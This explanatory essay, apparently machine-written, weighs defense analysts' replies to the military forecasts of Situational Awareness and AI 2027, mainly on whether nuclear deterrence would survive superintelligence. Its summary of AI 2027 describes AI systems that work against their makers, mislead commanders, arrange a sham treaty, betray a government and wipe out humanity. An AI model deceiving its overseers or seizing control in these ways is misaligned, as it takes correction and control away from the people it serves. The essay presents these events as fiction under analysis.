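# How defense analysts answered the military claims of AI 2027 and Situational Awareness

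## What the two forecasts say about war, and when

According to two forecasts, superhuman AI could overturn the military balance between the United States and China within a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner's long essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, makes most of its military argument in the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail". *AI 2027*, published the following spring by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a story about the coming years, told mostly month by month, with two endings. Military officers, officials and scholars of war have since responded to these claims, sometimes without naming the texts.

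Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. According to Aalborg University, which sets the chapter as course reading, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, and he later founded an investment fund focused on AI. In the essay, which runs to 165 pages, as Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he urges the American government to treat AI as a matter of national survival by securing the laboratories against spies, keeping the biggest data centers out of dictatorships, and building AI for defense.

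Daniel Kokotajlo, who also came from OpenAI, wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material to make it readable. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say their goal is predictive accuracy, and they recommend neither ending. They mostly describe what they expect people to do, including much that they would advise against, whereas Aschenbrenner mostly tells the United States what to do.

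Four terms recur throughout the dispute. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, or at all of them in the slightly stricter definition Kokotajlo and colleagues use. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that comes from AI doing the research that improves AI. Both forecasts depend on one to take AI from roughly human level to far beyond it in about a year. A decisive military advantage is a lead large enough to defeat or disarm any rival, including one with nuclear weapons.

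### The argument of June 2024

Aschenbrenner dates AGI only in passing, as "~2027?", where he remarks that AGI forecasts have converged with estimates of when China will be ready to invade Taiwan. He counts the later steps in months or years from AGI's arrival. The *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, puts his interval between AGI and vastly superhuman AI at about one year, which would mean roughly 2028.

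Aschenbrenner then argues that superintelligence would speed up weapons research. He pictures billions of automated scientists and engineers, each better than the best human and able to work without sleep, making a century's worth of military advances in less than a decade. At that speed, the twentieth century would have gone from horses and trenches to tank armies in a couple of years, to nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth and precision weapons a couple of years after that. Industry would speed up as well. Once robots can do physical labor, he thinks growth of tens of percent a year is plausible, along with the capacity to build millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He suggests that a country one to three years ahead in superintelligence might then have the kind of military advantage over its rival that the American-led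 coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War.

He extends this to nuclear powers, writing that the advantage would probably be large enough to destroy an adversary's nuclear deterrent before the adversary could use it. Strategists call that a disarming first strike. The standard protection against it is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack, and much of that protection comes from submarines and mobile launchers because they are hard to find. Aschenbrenner expects better sensor networks and analysis to find even the quietest submarines now at sea. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines, locate the nuclear forces, sabotage them and knock out their command. If any missiles were still launched, improved targeting could help intercept them, and robot factories could supply thousands of interceptors for each missile. He also allows for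 inventions that nobody can yet describe. His example is a way to switch off all nuclear weapons from a distance, though he doesn't explain how that might work.

Aschenbrenner is less confident about shorter leads. He thinks it is clear that older militaries would fall hopelessly behind "within a matter of years", and likely that the leader could take out a nuclear deterrent. He calls it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which a few months separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. This claim also relies on fewer kinds of weapons: hacking that shuts down an opponent's forces, limited drone swarms that threaten every opposing leader, and advanced bioweapons. An attacker might use these before it had spread superintelligence widely through its armed forces, whereas the sensor networks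 and thousands of interceptors would have to be manufactured first. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction might slow things down, but he thinks a decisive advantage needs nothing "godlike".

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the period before either side has a clear lead is dangerous in itself. Each side would have a strong incentive to disable the other's computing clusters before they produced a missile shield or a drone army, and he sees a real chance that the end of the race coincides with a world war. He thinks a safety treaty is fanciful while the race is close, since a few months gained by cheating might decide it. He proposes that a coalition of democracies build a healthy lead, perhaps two years, and use part of it to work on safety. Once it was clearly going to win, the United States would offer China noninterference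 in Chinese affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for a nonproliferation regime.

Aschenbrenner sees theft as the main threat to that plan. He argues that China can make adequate AI chips and can build power plants faster than the United States. He thinks American companies' better algorithms should still keep them ahead. But given the state of security in 2024, he expected China to steal either those algorithms or the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). With the weights of an automated AI researcher, China could start its own intelligence explosion.

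### The scenario of April 2025

*AI 2027* begins its military plot with much the same fear. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of the best programmers on AI research, but faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. By August it has an AI that is better than human researchers at all the cognitive work of AI research. Superintelligence follows in December 2027 in one ending and in April 2028 in the other.

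The military and espionage events in AI 2027 begin earlier, in mid-2026, when members of the Chinese Communist Party discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to cancel the West's advantage in chips. Late that year the Department of Defense starts buying more from OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, though bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the integration. In February 2027 China steals the weights of a system called Agent-2. A single copy is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies working in parallel can find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. The US President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage because China has by then moved 40 percent of its AI computing power into a closed-off and heavily guarded zone. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

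In the AI 2027 scenario, the White House grasps what is happening only in August 2027. Defense officials ask, without getting an answer, what follows if AI undermines nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" in cyberwarfare. The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to physically attack Chinese data centers as a last resort. Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty, but the idea is less popular than widening the American lead. China is two months behind at this point, and hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, the source of more than 80 percent of American AI chips.

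AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, a system that shows signs of working against its makers. In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. China's leader understands that a sufficiently advanced AI could let the United States bring down his government, and in November he offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, but the US President refuses. During 2028 the next system, Agent-5, convinces American commanders that China is preparing terrifying new weapons, including weapons for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike, while Chinese systems make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both governments open special economic zones where AI plans production and the usual permits do not apply. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a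 month.

In 2029 both sides have insect-sized drones that can poison infantry unnoticed, new interceptors against intercontinental missiles, and new missiles that are harder to intercept. The two sides then agree to stop the build-up and replace their AI systems with a joint successor. The agreement is a sham arranged by the two sides' superintelligences. In mid-2030 the successor system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

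In AI 2027's other ending, the slowdown, the committee votes to pull back. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 off and trains more transparent systems, but loses its lead by doing so. By December 2027 the United States and China have AI of similar capability, and neither can break into the other's networks. But the United States has merged its AI companies' computing power and now has five times as much as China. China therefore wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it cannot get one. Diplomats debate the options but do not settle on one.

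In February 2028 the newest American system, Safer-3, gives the President three options: hold back and let China overtake the United States, race until the United States can crush China militarily or destroy it from within, or make a deal. He chooses to race, an option labeled "We win, they lose". By May the new factories are running. Most of the robots they make go to industry, but many are drones and missiles. The two countries' superintelligences negotiate a treaty in July, and the danger of war recedes in August as each side begins replacing its chips under inspection. Around 2030 protests in China grow into a bloodless, drone-assisted coup that the AI systems had planned for years. Countries then join a world government that is branded as the United Nations but obviously controlled by the United States.

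*AI 2027* contains no war between the United States and China. In the race ending, the American lead is two months in September 2027 and three in November, but nobody uses it to disarm China. In the slowdown ending, China's arsenal still matters in February 2028, when Safer-3, an AI that already beats top experts at nearly every cognitive task, warns the President that racing could provoke a nuclear war. When China's government falls, it is because its own AI systems have betrayed it. Aschenbrenner instead describes one state using superintelligence to defeat another. In *AI 2027*, both governments hand more and more authority to AI systems because they fear each other's weapons, and in the race ending they lose everything to those systems.

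### Story and forecast

In a summary separate from the AI 2027 story, Kokotajlo and colleagues make forecasts in their own name. They write that the leading country will "by default" accumulate a decisive technological and military advantage. The race will end in war, a deal or effective surrender, they say, and a country facing surrender may choose to fight. They also say that no American AI project is on track to be secure by 2027 against states that want to steal its models. They give no dates for the claims about advantage and how the race ends, and they do not explain there how anyone would defeat a nuclear power.

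The Pentagon's strike plan, the treaty of July 2028 and the coup in AI 2027 are illustrations. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they explored many other branches and are not particularly attached to this one. They extrapolate existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores up to the end of 2026. In 2027 AI starts to speed up AI research, and the forecast becomes less certain. The pace of that year, from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that surpasses everyone at everything, is roughly their median guess, but they find it plausible that progress would be up to five times slower or faster. They compare predicting the months after October 2027 to predicting the chess moves of a much stronger player.

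On November 22, 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the AI 2027 site "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they do not know exactly when AGI will arrive, and that the year in the title was their mode, the single most likely year, at the time of publication, while their medians were somewhat later. The median can be later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose someone gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, gives the years before it 10 percent in total, and spreads the remaining 70 percent thinly over the following decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median, the point with half the probability on either side, falls well after it.

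According to a further note from December 2025, Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030 when the scenario came out. The group has since revised its dates. The foreword to the printable edition was less specific than the title, calling it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. Still, the group chose to put a year in the title and should expect readers to hold it to that year.

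If superintelligence arrived later than forecast, that would delay the military advantage both texts predict but would not refute their claims, since the advantage depends on superintelligence and not on its date. A slower intelligence explosion would weaken the claims more, because the trailing country would have time to catch up or prepare. Aschenbrenner's claim about a lead of months depends on the explosion being fast.

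| When | Claim or event | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2027 | AGI arrives | Situational Awareness | Asserted, with a question mark |
| About a year after AGI | Vastly superhuman AI | *Summary of Situational Awareness* | Asserted |
| Within years of superintelligence | Older militaries can no longer compete | Situational Awareness | Asserted as clear |
| No date | The leader can destroy a nuclear deterrent | Situational Awareness | Asserted as likely |
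| During a rapid intelligence explosion | A lead of months could be decisive | Situational Awareness | Asserted as plausible |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2's weights | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Story, both endings |
| August 2027 | Officials ask about deterrence and a six-month lead; the Pentagon plans strikes on data centers | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Story, both endings |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence arrives | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Story, race ending |
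| December 2027 | China considers war | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Story, slowdown ending |
| 2028 | Both countries mass-produce robots and new weapons | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Story, both endings |
| July 2028 | Treaty | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Story, slowdown ending |
| 2029 | Treaty, secretly a bargain between the AI systems | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Story, race ending |
| Around 2030 | Drone-assisted coup in China | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Story, slowdown ending |
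| Mid-2030 | AI kills nearly all of humanity | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Story, race ending |
| No date | The leading country gains a decisive advantage; the race ends in war, a deal or effective surrender | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Asserted |

### The critics and their targets

The people who have answered in print are former officials, serving and former officers, scholars of war and security commentators. Few go through either text line by line. Some name Aschenbrenner's essay, the AI Futures Project's scenario or both, while others attack the general claim that AI will soon bring overwhelming military superiority. An objection that fits one text well can fit the other rather badly.

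| Objection or dispute | What it meets in Situational Awareness | What it meets in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrence would survive | A direct claim that the leader could probably destroy a deterrent, with a list of means | A question that officials ask in the story, and a general assertion of decisive advantage outside it |
| Armed forces change slowly | A claim about years that needs factories and new forces, and a claim about months that largely avoids them | Slow procurement in 2026, then mass production of weapons under AI direction in 2028 |
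| The forecasts misunderstand war and exaggerate the threat | An inference from technological lead to victory, and a call to win the race | An arms race that AI systems inflame, and no war between the two countries |
| Whether states would attack preventively | A prediction of strong incentives to disable a rival's computing clusters | An American strike plan and Chinese talk of war, neither of which anyone carries out |
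| The dates are too early | One tentative date for AGI | A dated plot, built on the year its writers thought most likely |

Some military writers accept the premise of a race and want the armed forces to prepare for it. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, Zweibelson argues that the arrival of AGI within a decade or sooner demands a new philosophy of war. He wants the "Free World" to win the race and also avert the existential risks that any winner would still face. His argument concerns AGI in general, and his timeline is broad enough to include both forecasts without depending on 2027.

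## The argument that nuclear deterrence would survive

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (September 2025). RAND, an American research organization, commissioned the collection with Perry World House, a center at the University of Pennsylvania. Fearon's first footnote cites *Situational Awareness* among many works that liken the military effect of AI to that of nuclear weapons. He answers this general claim and doesn't go through Aschenbrenner's essay line by line, but the two means he examines, destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons and shooting them down, are also the two on which Aschenbrenner mostly relies.

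Fearon uses the term AGI much more broadly than the forecasters do. He applies it to everything from today's language models to superintelligence, because he wants to answer the revolutionary claims people have made about all of them. He says his argument doesn't depend much on when the stronger systems arrive, so someone could accept 2027 as the date and still agree with him. Short timelines do worry him, but because governments might panic.

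### What nuclear weapons changed

Fearon starts from the nuclear revolution, the thesis that states able to destroy each other's cities cannot safely conquer one another, whatever their other forces. He follows the Cold War strategist Thomas Schelling, who stressed that a state can use nuclear weapons on an enemy's population without first defeating the enemy's army. An invader might destroy every tank and aircraft the defender has and still lose its own capital. People often attribute the difficulty of conquest to the size of the explosions instead.

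His main example is North Korea. South Korea has more than twice as many people, the United States about 14 times as many and China roughly 50 times as many, and all three have far larger economies. Before nuclear weapons, a country in that position would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another. North Korea can now deter an invasion by itself. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they don't make it any easier to depose Kim Jong Un as long as some North Korean weapons would probably survive an attack. The American advantage also hasn't persuaded Kim to stop building weapons. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* similarly argues that although the United States is 15 times wealthier than Russia, there is a limit to what it can force Russia to do.

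Fearon compares great-power war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger, stronger or more skillful side could win even if it cared less about the prize. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or, at the extreme, by using a few nuclear weapons. A country whose army is losing can still raise the bid, and its opponent then has to decide whether the prize is worth the risk. The result depends at least as much on how strongly each side cares as on which has the better army. Kim plausibly cares more about keeping power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

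Aschenbrenner envisions robot factories, billions of drones and economic growth of tens of percent a year. These would make a country far stronger in a conventional war, but on Fearon's account they would do little for it in a nuclear standoff, because the weaker side could still threaten its cities.

The argument still leaves plenty of room for war. Fearon expects early users of AGI on the battlefield to have an edge against countries without nuclear weapons, and sometimes against nuclear powers over territory that isn't vital to them. He mentions that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also thinks China could use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan, and he lists Taiwan among the disputes that nuclear powers might care about enough to run serious risks. In *AI 2027* the United States and China both reposition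 forces around the island, and Fearon's argument does not rule out a war there.

### A disarming first strike

To escape the nuclear revolution, a country would need either a successful disarming first strike or a perfect or nearly perfect defense. For a first strike, Fearon argues, the attacker would have to find and destroy several submarines at the same moment, along with road-mobile missile launchers, bombers that may be hidden or airborne, and any buried stores of weapons that could rearm them. AI might enormously improve the analysis of sensor data, but the attack would still depend on a great deal of hardware working as intended, and on people for every task that nobody had automated. Automating those tasks would add more hardware and software that could fail. Fearon describes thousands of uncertain steps that no one can rehearse against a real opponent. He contrasts this with a national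 air traffic system, which is also very complex but can be tested by its operators.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the number of steps matters so much. Suppose a first strike has 1,000 steps, each step works 99.9 percent of the time, failures are independent, and a single failure makes the whole strike fail. The chance that every step works is 0.999 to the 1,000th power, or about 37 percent. The table shows how this chance changes with better equipment or more steps.

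| Reliability of each step | Chance that 1,000 steps all succeed | Chance that 10,000 steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99% | 90% |

AI could therefore make a successful strike much more likely by making each step more reliable. Cutting the failure rate of each step to a tenth would raise the strike's chance of success from poor to nine in ten. Backups would help even more. If an attacker could try each step twice, with the second attempt independent of the first, the reliability of each step would rise from 99.9 percent to 99.9999 percent, and the whole strike would succeed about 99.9 percent of the time. The defender can lower the attacker's odds by adding steps, for instance by building decoys that the attacker must also deal with.

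Failures tend to come in groups, which also raises the chance that every step works. Suppose half of each step's risk comes from one shared cause, such as a software error, and the other half is independent. The chance of complete success rises from 37 to about 61 percent. If the failures always occurred together, it would be 99.9 percent. But a shared failure is much worse when it happens. A flaw that makes one sensor mistake a decoy for a launcher may affect all of them, which could leave most of the enemy's arsenal intact. The backups in the previous example would also help far less, since the second attempt might fail for the same reason as the first.

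The example treats the 99.9 percent as known, but in a real first strike it would not be. Fearon cannot see how even AGI could reliably estimate the odds for so many uncertain steps without real-world tests. Better engineering could improve the odds, but it does less to answer this objection, since a leader would still have to risk losing cities on an untested estimate. He allows that an attacker might tolerate some minor equipment failures, but missing a submarine would be far more serious because one boat can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

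A defender who feared such a strike could do more than use decoys. Fearon suggests hiding weapons in the oceans, in remote orbits or inside the attacker's own country. If AI made the seas transparent, as Aschenbrenner expects, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. Fearon credits that idea to Andrew Lim. Fearon also points out that Russia has already taken similar steps against a much weaker threat. Its worries about American missile defense seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a fast, long-range, uncrewed torpedo with nuclear propulsion.

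The attacker might try hacking instead, either to cut the enemy's leaders off from their weapons or to damage the launchers. Fearon recommends defending against this with air gaps, which physically separate a computer system from outside networks. Nuclear forces must already have them to a significant degree, and he thinks governments could apply them much more rigorously. Some orders have to travel by radio, but he would be surprised if strong encryption and printed tables of random codes could not protect them. Even if the attacker cut communications, it would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

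### Near-perfect defense

Fearon thinks the physical and engineering obstacles to a perfect missile shield are even worse than those to a first strike. An opponent can use hypersonic missiles, which maneuver at very high speed, or send warheads partway around the earth in orbit, and both can change path unpredictably. Decoys multiply the objects the defender has to track. If AI might hijack a missile's guidance signals, crews can program the missile beforehand and let it fly without further contact, though Fearon admits this would be dangerous.

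A missile shield also cannot stop a bomb that arrives some other way. Smugglers bring large amounts of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and Fearon asks why a state could not bring in small nuclear devices by the same routes. It could also release underwater drones from a merchant ship near a large port. He notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against Russian airfields. Aschenbrenner's thousands of interceptors for each missile would not stop such attacks. The United States would have to find weapons that an enemy had hidden inside the country, perhaps years earlier, and be sure that none remained.

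Fearon treats a first strike and missile defense as separate routes, but an attacker could combine them. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that the stronger a country's missile defense, the less thorough its first strike has to be. The blogger pimpale similarly argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could produce several advances at once, including ways to locate submarines and mobile launchers, more precise missiles, and defenses against the enemy's remaining weapons. Aschenbrenner has the same combination in mind when he writes of intercepting any missiles that survive.

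Suppose a country has 300 warheads. A first strike that destroys 95 percent of them would leave 15, and a shield that stops 90 percent of incoming warheads would let 30 through if the country fired all 300. Neither is good enough alone, but together they would reduce the expected number of explosions to 1.5. Even then, if each of the 15 surviving warheads has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting through, the chance that none does is only about 21 percent. The shield would have to stop 99.3 percent of them to raise that chance to 90 percent.

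So the combination weakens Fearon's case without overturning it. How much depends on what losses a leader would accept. In this example, a government determined not to lose a single city would still be deterred, but one that believed its survival was at stake might not be. The calculation counts only missile-delivered warheads that the attacker knows about.

### AGI Calvinball

Fearon calls debates in which AGI may have any power that the laws of physics allow "Calvinball," after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. In his example of such a debate, if AGI could take over a country's nuclear command system, the country could disconnect the system from outside networks. If AGI instead brainwashed or blackmailed the operators, or even the country's leaders, Fearon has no answer, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among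 the five biggest problems in such a world. If AGI built a perfect missile shield, the enemy could smuggle its bombs in. He replies "That would really be something" to the further suggestion that AGI could detect all the smuggling.

He complains that this kind of debate can't guide policy, since for every defense someone can imagine a power that defeats it. He adds that the premise doesn't even support a race. If AGI offered godlike powers, no safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust their own leaders with them, and the only rational course would be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere.

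Aschenbrenner does this with his remote off switch for nuclear weapons. His sensor networks, tiny drones and interceptors are more specific, so they need the kind of answer Fearon gives elsewhere in the chapter. A defender of Aschenbrenner could reply that nobody in 1900 could have described an atomic bomb, so our inability to name an invention is weak evidence against it. That is a good reason to allow for surprises, but a much weaker one for calling the end of deterrence likely, as Aschenbrenner does.

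Fearon focuses on what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not travel faster than light, or predict which way an army would attack if the general had chosen the route by tossing a coin in private. Physics might allow such a prediction in principle, but the AI would lack the necessary information, at least until the order went out. He thinks it also could not predict whether the United States and China will go to war in 2028, because too many invisible interactions affect the outcome. It might offer a probability, but there would be no real test data to check it against.

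Edward Geist and Alvin Moon address the same question in a 2025 RAND working paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, described in its subtitle as a preliminary framework for identifying fundamental limits on AGI. According to Fearon, they discuss limits set by the laws of physics and by computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires as it grows.

Moving a hidden weapon at random makes its location harder to predict, but doesn't prevent an attacker from seeing it. A satellite overhead can still see a missile truck whose driver picks each turn by tossing a coin. Whether mobile forces can stay hidden therefore depends on how well an attacker can observe them and interpret what its sensors pick up.

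### Hidden forces and the limits of computing

Geist wrote a book on this problem, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), and Fearon relies on it for much of his case against a first strike. The book is mainly about sensor fusion, which means combining data from many instruments into one picture of where things are. Lin's review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), explains that American commanders have expected a complete picture of the battlefield since the Gulf War of 1991. In 1996 the Air Force's chief of staff predicted that in the first quarter of the new century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. Geist argues that such hopes keep failing for reasons that better computers won't remove.

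One of Geist's two reasons is that the data may be wrong, because a sensor is faulty or an enemy planted the information. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory about which ones are unreliable, but any data that might support the theory could be unreliable too. Lin considers this reason the easier of the two to understand.

Geist's other reason is computational complexity. Any set of sensor readings is consistent with many different arrangements of forces on the ground. More data rule out some arrangements but also add to the work of checking which ones still fit, and in Lin's account the need for computing power grows faster than anyone can supply it. If each of 10 objects might be a real launcher or a decoy, there are 1,024 possible combinations. With 50 objects there are about a million billion, and with 100 there are more than a billion billion billion. A good program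 would not check them one by one, but for some problems of this kind no known method avoids such growth in the hardest cases, and an answer is useless if it arrives after the launchers have moved.

According to Fearon, Geist concludes that AGI certainly could not solve the sensor fusion problems involved in a disarming first strike, and that even quantum computers might not help. Fearon more cautiously says that the problem may be intractable, and he also bases his argument on the number of steps in such a strike and the impossibility of testing them.

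The caution seems right. Lin says every strategic analyst should read the book, but he describes two ways around the result. First, the result applies only to the worst possible battlefield. A system might do well in ordinary cases, and perhaps only those would come up. Second, an approximate answer often takes far less computing than the best one. Someone who understands the problem well enough to make good simplifying assumptions can sometimes guarantee how close the approximation will be, though the guarantee fails if those assumptions are wrong.

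People who write about AI in general have long argued over the same point. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) uses computational complexity as an argument against unlimited machine intelligence, but concedes that much of AI consists of finding workable shortcuts for problems that are intractable in the worst case, though these shortcuts have limits too. *10 quick takes about AGI* denies that complexity theory has practical implications for what AI can do, because the theory's results mostly concern exact methods that must work for every possible case. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects that such arguments ignore how much a small advantage in intelligence can matter. Neither objection is a reply to Geist, but both apply to the strong version of his claim.

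Nuclear forces are a special case in two ways that support Geist's argument. Approximate answers are often good enough in business or engineering, but finding nine out of ten submarines does not disarm an enemy. It might come closer to doing so if the attacker also had a strong missile shield, for the reason AI Frontiers gives. The defender also has some control over how hard the search is, and has every reason to create the worst cases that a designer would like to rule out.

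Geist expects AI to help with that. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine", which would make deception more effective and so help deterrence hold. Another review of the book, Karadeniz's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2025), reports Geist's view that adversaries still avoid detection through mobility, ambiguity and complicated surroundings, despite great advances in sensors. Lin adds that the defender knows its own launchers and submarines better than the attacker does. It can simulate an attack on them and test its countermeasures in advance, while the attacker has to guess what they are.

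This has some historical support. When radar exposed bombers, air forces began jamming it, dropping metal strips to confuse it, and flying low. When missile defenses appeared, countries put several warheads on each missile and added devices to help the warheads get through. Lin expects the same to happen with mobile launchers and submarines. But in the earlier cases, both sides were developing their technology at a human pace. In the forecasts, only one side has superintelligence for a period, and it is much less clear that the other could respond in time.

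### Whether the defender would have time

Fearon concedes some of this in his discussion of conventional war. He says a country could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least in the short run, if it alone could find all the weaknesses in its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications and targeting. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. He also says that speed could matter when a defender tries to protect its conventional missiles, and that having time to build and adjust would help. The defenses he has in mind follow the same principles as those for nuclear forces, so the concession about time is hard to confine to conventional war.

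Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, make this point in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They compare defense planning to two clocks, one for the pace at which a country develops its weapons and one for the pace of science elsewhere. Planners have relied on the two clocks staying in step. For example, a submarine can serve for decades only if nobody finds an easy way to detect it in that time.

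They expect AI to speed up the second clock, and they give three examples in which it already has:

- Predictions of the most difficult protein structures rose from about 14 to 32 percent accuracy between 1994 and 2016. At that rate they would have reached the level of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein system, only in the 2070s.
- FourCastNet, an AI weather model, reportedly runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. Faster computers alone would not have brought that speed until 2045.
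- An AI search found nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds. Researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year, a pace at which the same number would have taken more than a century.

Nuclear forces take a long time to build and change. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, the next vessel to carry American nuclear missiles, formally began in 2020, and Generous and colleagues give 2031 as the scheduled finish. The navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even modest changes to warheads typically take about ten years. Generous and colleagues write that if AI speeds up science appreciably, it may be impossible to stay ahead of an adversary on such schedules. They also doubt that any credible change to present systems would protect those systems against weaknesses that AI finds.

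Building a submarine takes eleven years, far longer than the single year Aschenbrenner puts between AGI and vastly superhuman AI. But many of Fearon's countermeasures take much less time. A navy can change its patrol routes, and a government can tighten its air gaps, print code tables or build decoys. The attacker faces delays too, because Fearon's gap between an idea and a fielded weapon also applies to sensor networks and interceptors. The three examples from Los Alamos are all feats of calculation, and none shows that AI can find a submarine. Generous and colleagues themselves say that, to the best of their knowledge, AI has not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they warn that a country that made one would try to keep it secret.

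Generous and colleagues propose a remedy similar to Fearon's. They would prepare many different ways to retaliate, so that no single breakthrough could defeat them all. They say the United States has already developed many options that it chose not to deploy, and that AI will help find more. With constant innovation, they argue, the country could probably always respond with consequences that an aggressor would not accept. They therefore disagree with Fearon mostly about the present arsenal and the time available to change it. They are also writing about the American deterrent, whereas in Aschenbrenner's argument America's rival is at risk of losing its deterrent. The Columbia schedule shows how slowly the United States builds submarines, which is only indirect evidence of how fast China could adapt.

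Both sides accept that adapting would be dangerous. Generous and colleagues see an obvious risk of a destabilizing arms race, and Fearon says efforts to restore a weakened deterrent may bring new dangers as well as costs. Bombs hidden in foreign cities, or missiles that nobody can contact after launch, would preserve deterrence, but few governments would want to rely on them. Horowitz (2026), who co-edited the volume containing Fearon's chapter, thinks nuclear powers with less confidence in their second-strike forces are more likely to use AI in ways that could let a crisis escalate at machine speed.

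That confidence could weaken well before anyone could carry out a disarming strike. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reported on an earlier RAND study, co-written by Geist, which warned that even a modest improvement in combining data about enemy missiles might badly damage a country's sense of security. Fear of a disarming strike could then motivate a war even if the strike would fail. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely because few leaders would think the advantage worth the risk. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will shoot first.

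### Dangers that retaliation does not prevent

If deterrence would hold, there is less reason to race. Fearon concludes that the fear of China getting AGI first doesn't justify an intensive arms race or attacks to prevent it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar view in *Against racing to AGI*. They quote Aschenbrenner as a proponent of racing and cite *AI 2027* as a work that predicts a race but doesn't endorse one. They question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers, and note that if it couldn't, the losers might catch up in time.

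Fearon expects the worst effects on security to come from individuals and small groups, whom AGI could help to make biological, chemical or perhaps radiological weapons and to spread propaganda that destroys trust in government. A threat of nuclear retaliation is of little use against a terrorist with no country to defend, and it may also fail against a state that hides its part in an attack. Generous and colleagues say, for example, that a sophisticated cyberattack or a slow-acting biological weapon might leave the victim unsure whom to punish.

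They also consider an AI outside human control. Such a system might not weigh costs as a government does, and it might have copies in many places, so the usual threats might not deter it. Fearon says that he has no considered views on artificial agents that threaten global security, so his argument does not cover a large part of *AI 2027*. His chapter is a serious challenge to Kokotajlo and colleagues' general claim that the leading country will gain a decisive advantage. But their story is largely consistent with his view of the danger of attacking a nuclear power. When governments fall in the story, their own AI systems bring them down, which undetectable submarines would not have prevented.

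## The argument that armed forces change slowly

Before a new AI system can help win a war, someone has to turn it into equipment, work out how to fight with it, and train units to do so. Military writers call this work adoption. Many of them think adoption would take longer than either forecast allows, even if superhuman AI arrived on schedule. The objection applies equally to conventional and nuclear war, and most people who make it have worked inside the institutions they describe.

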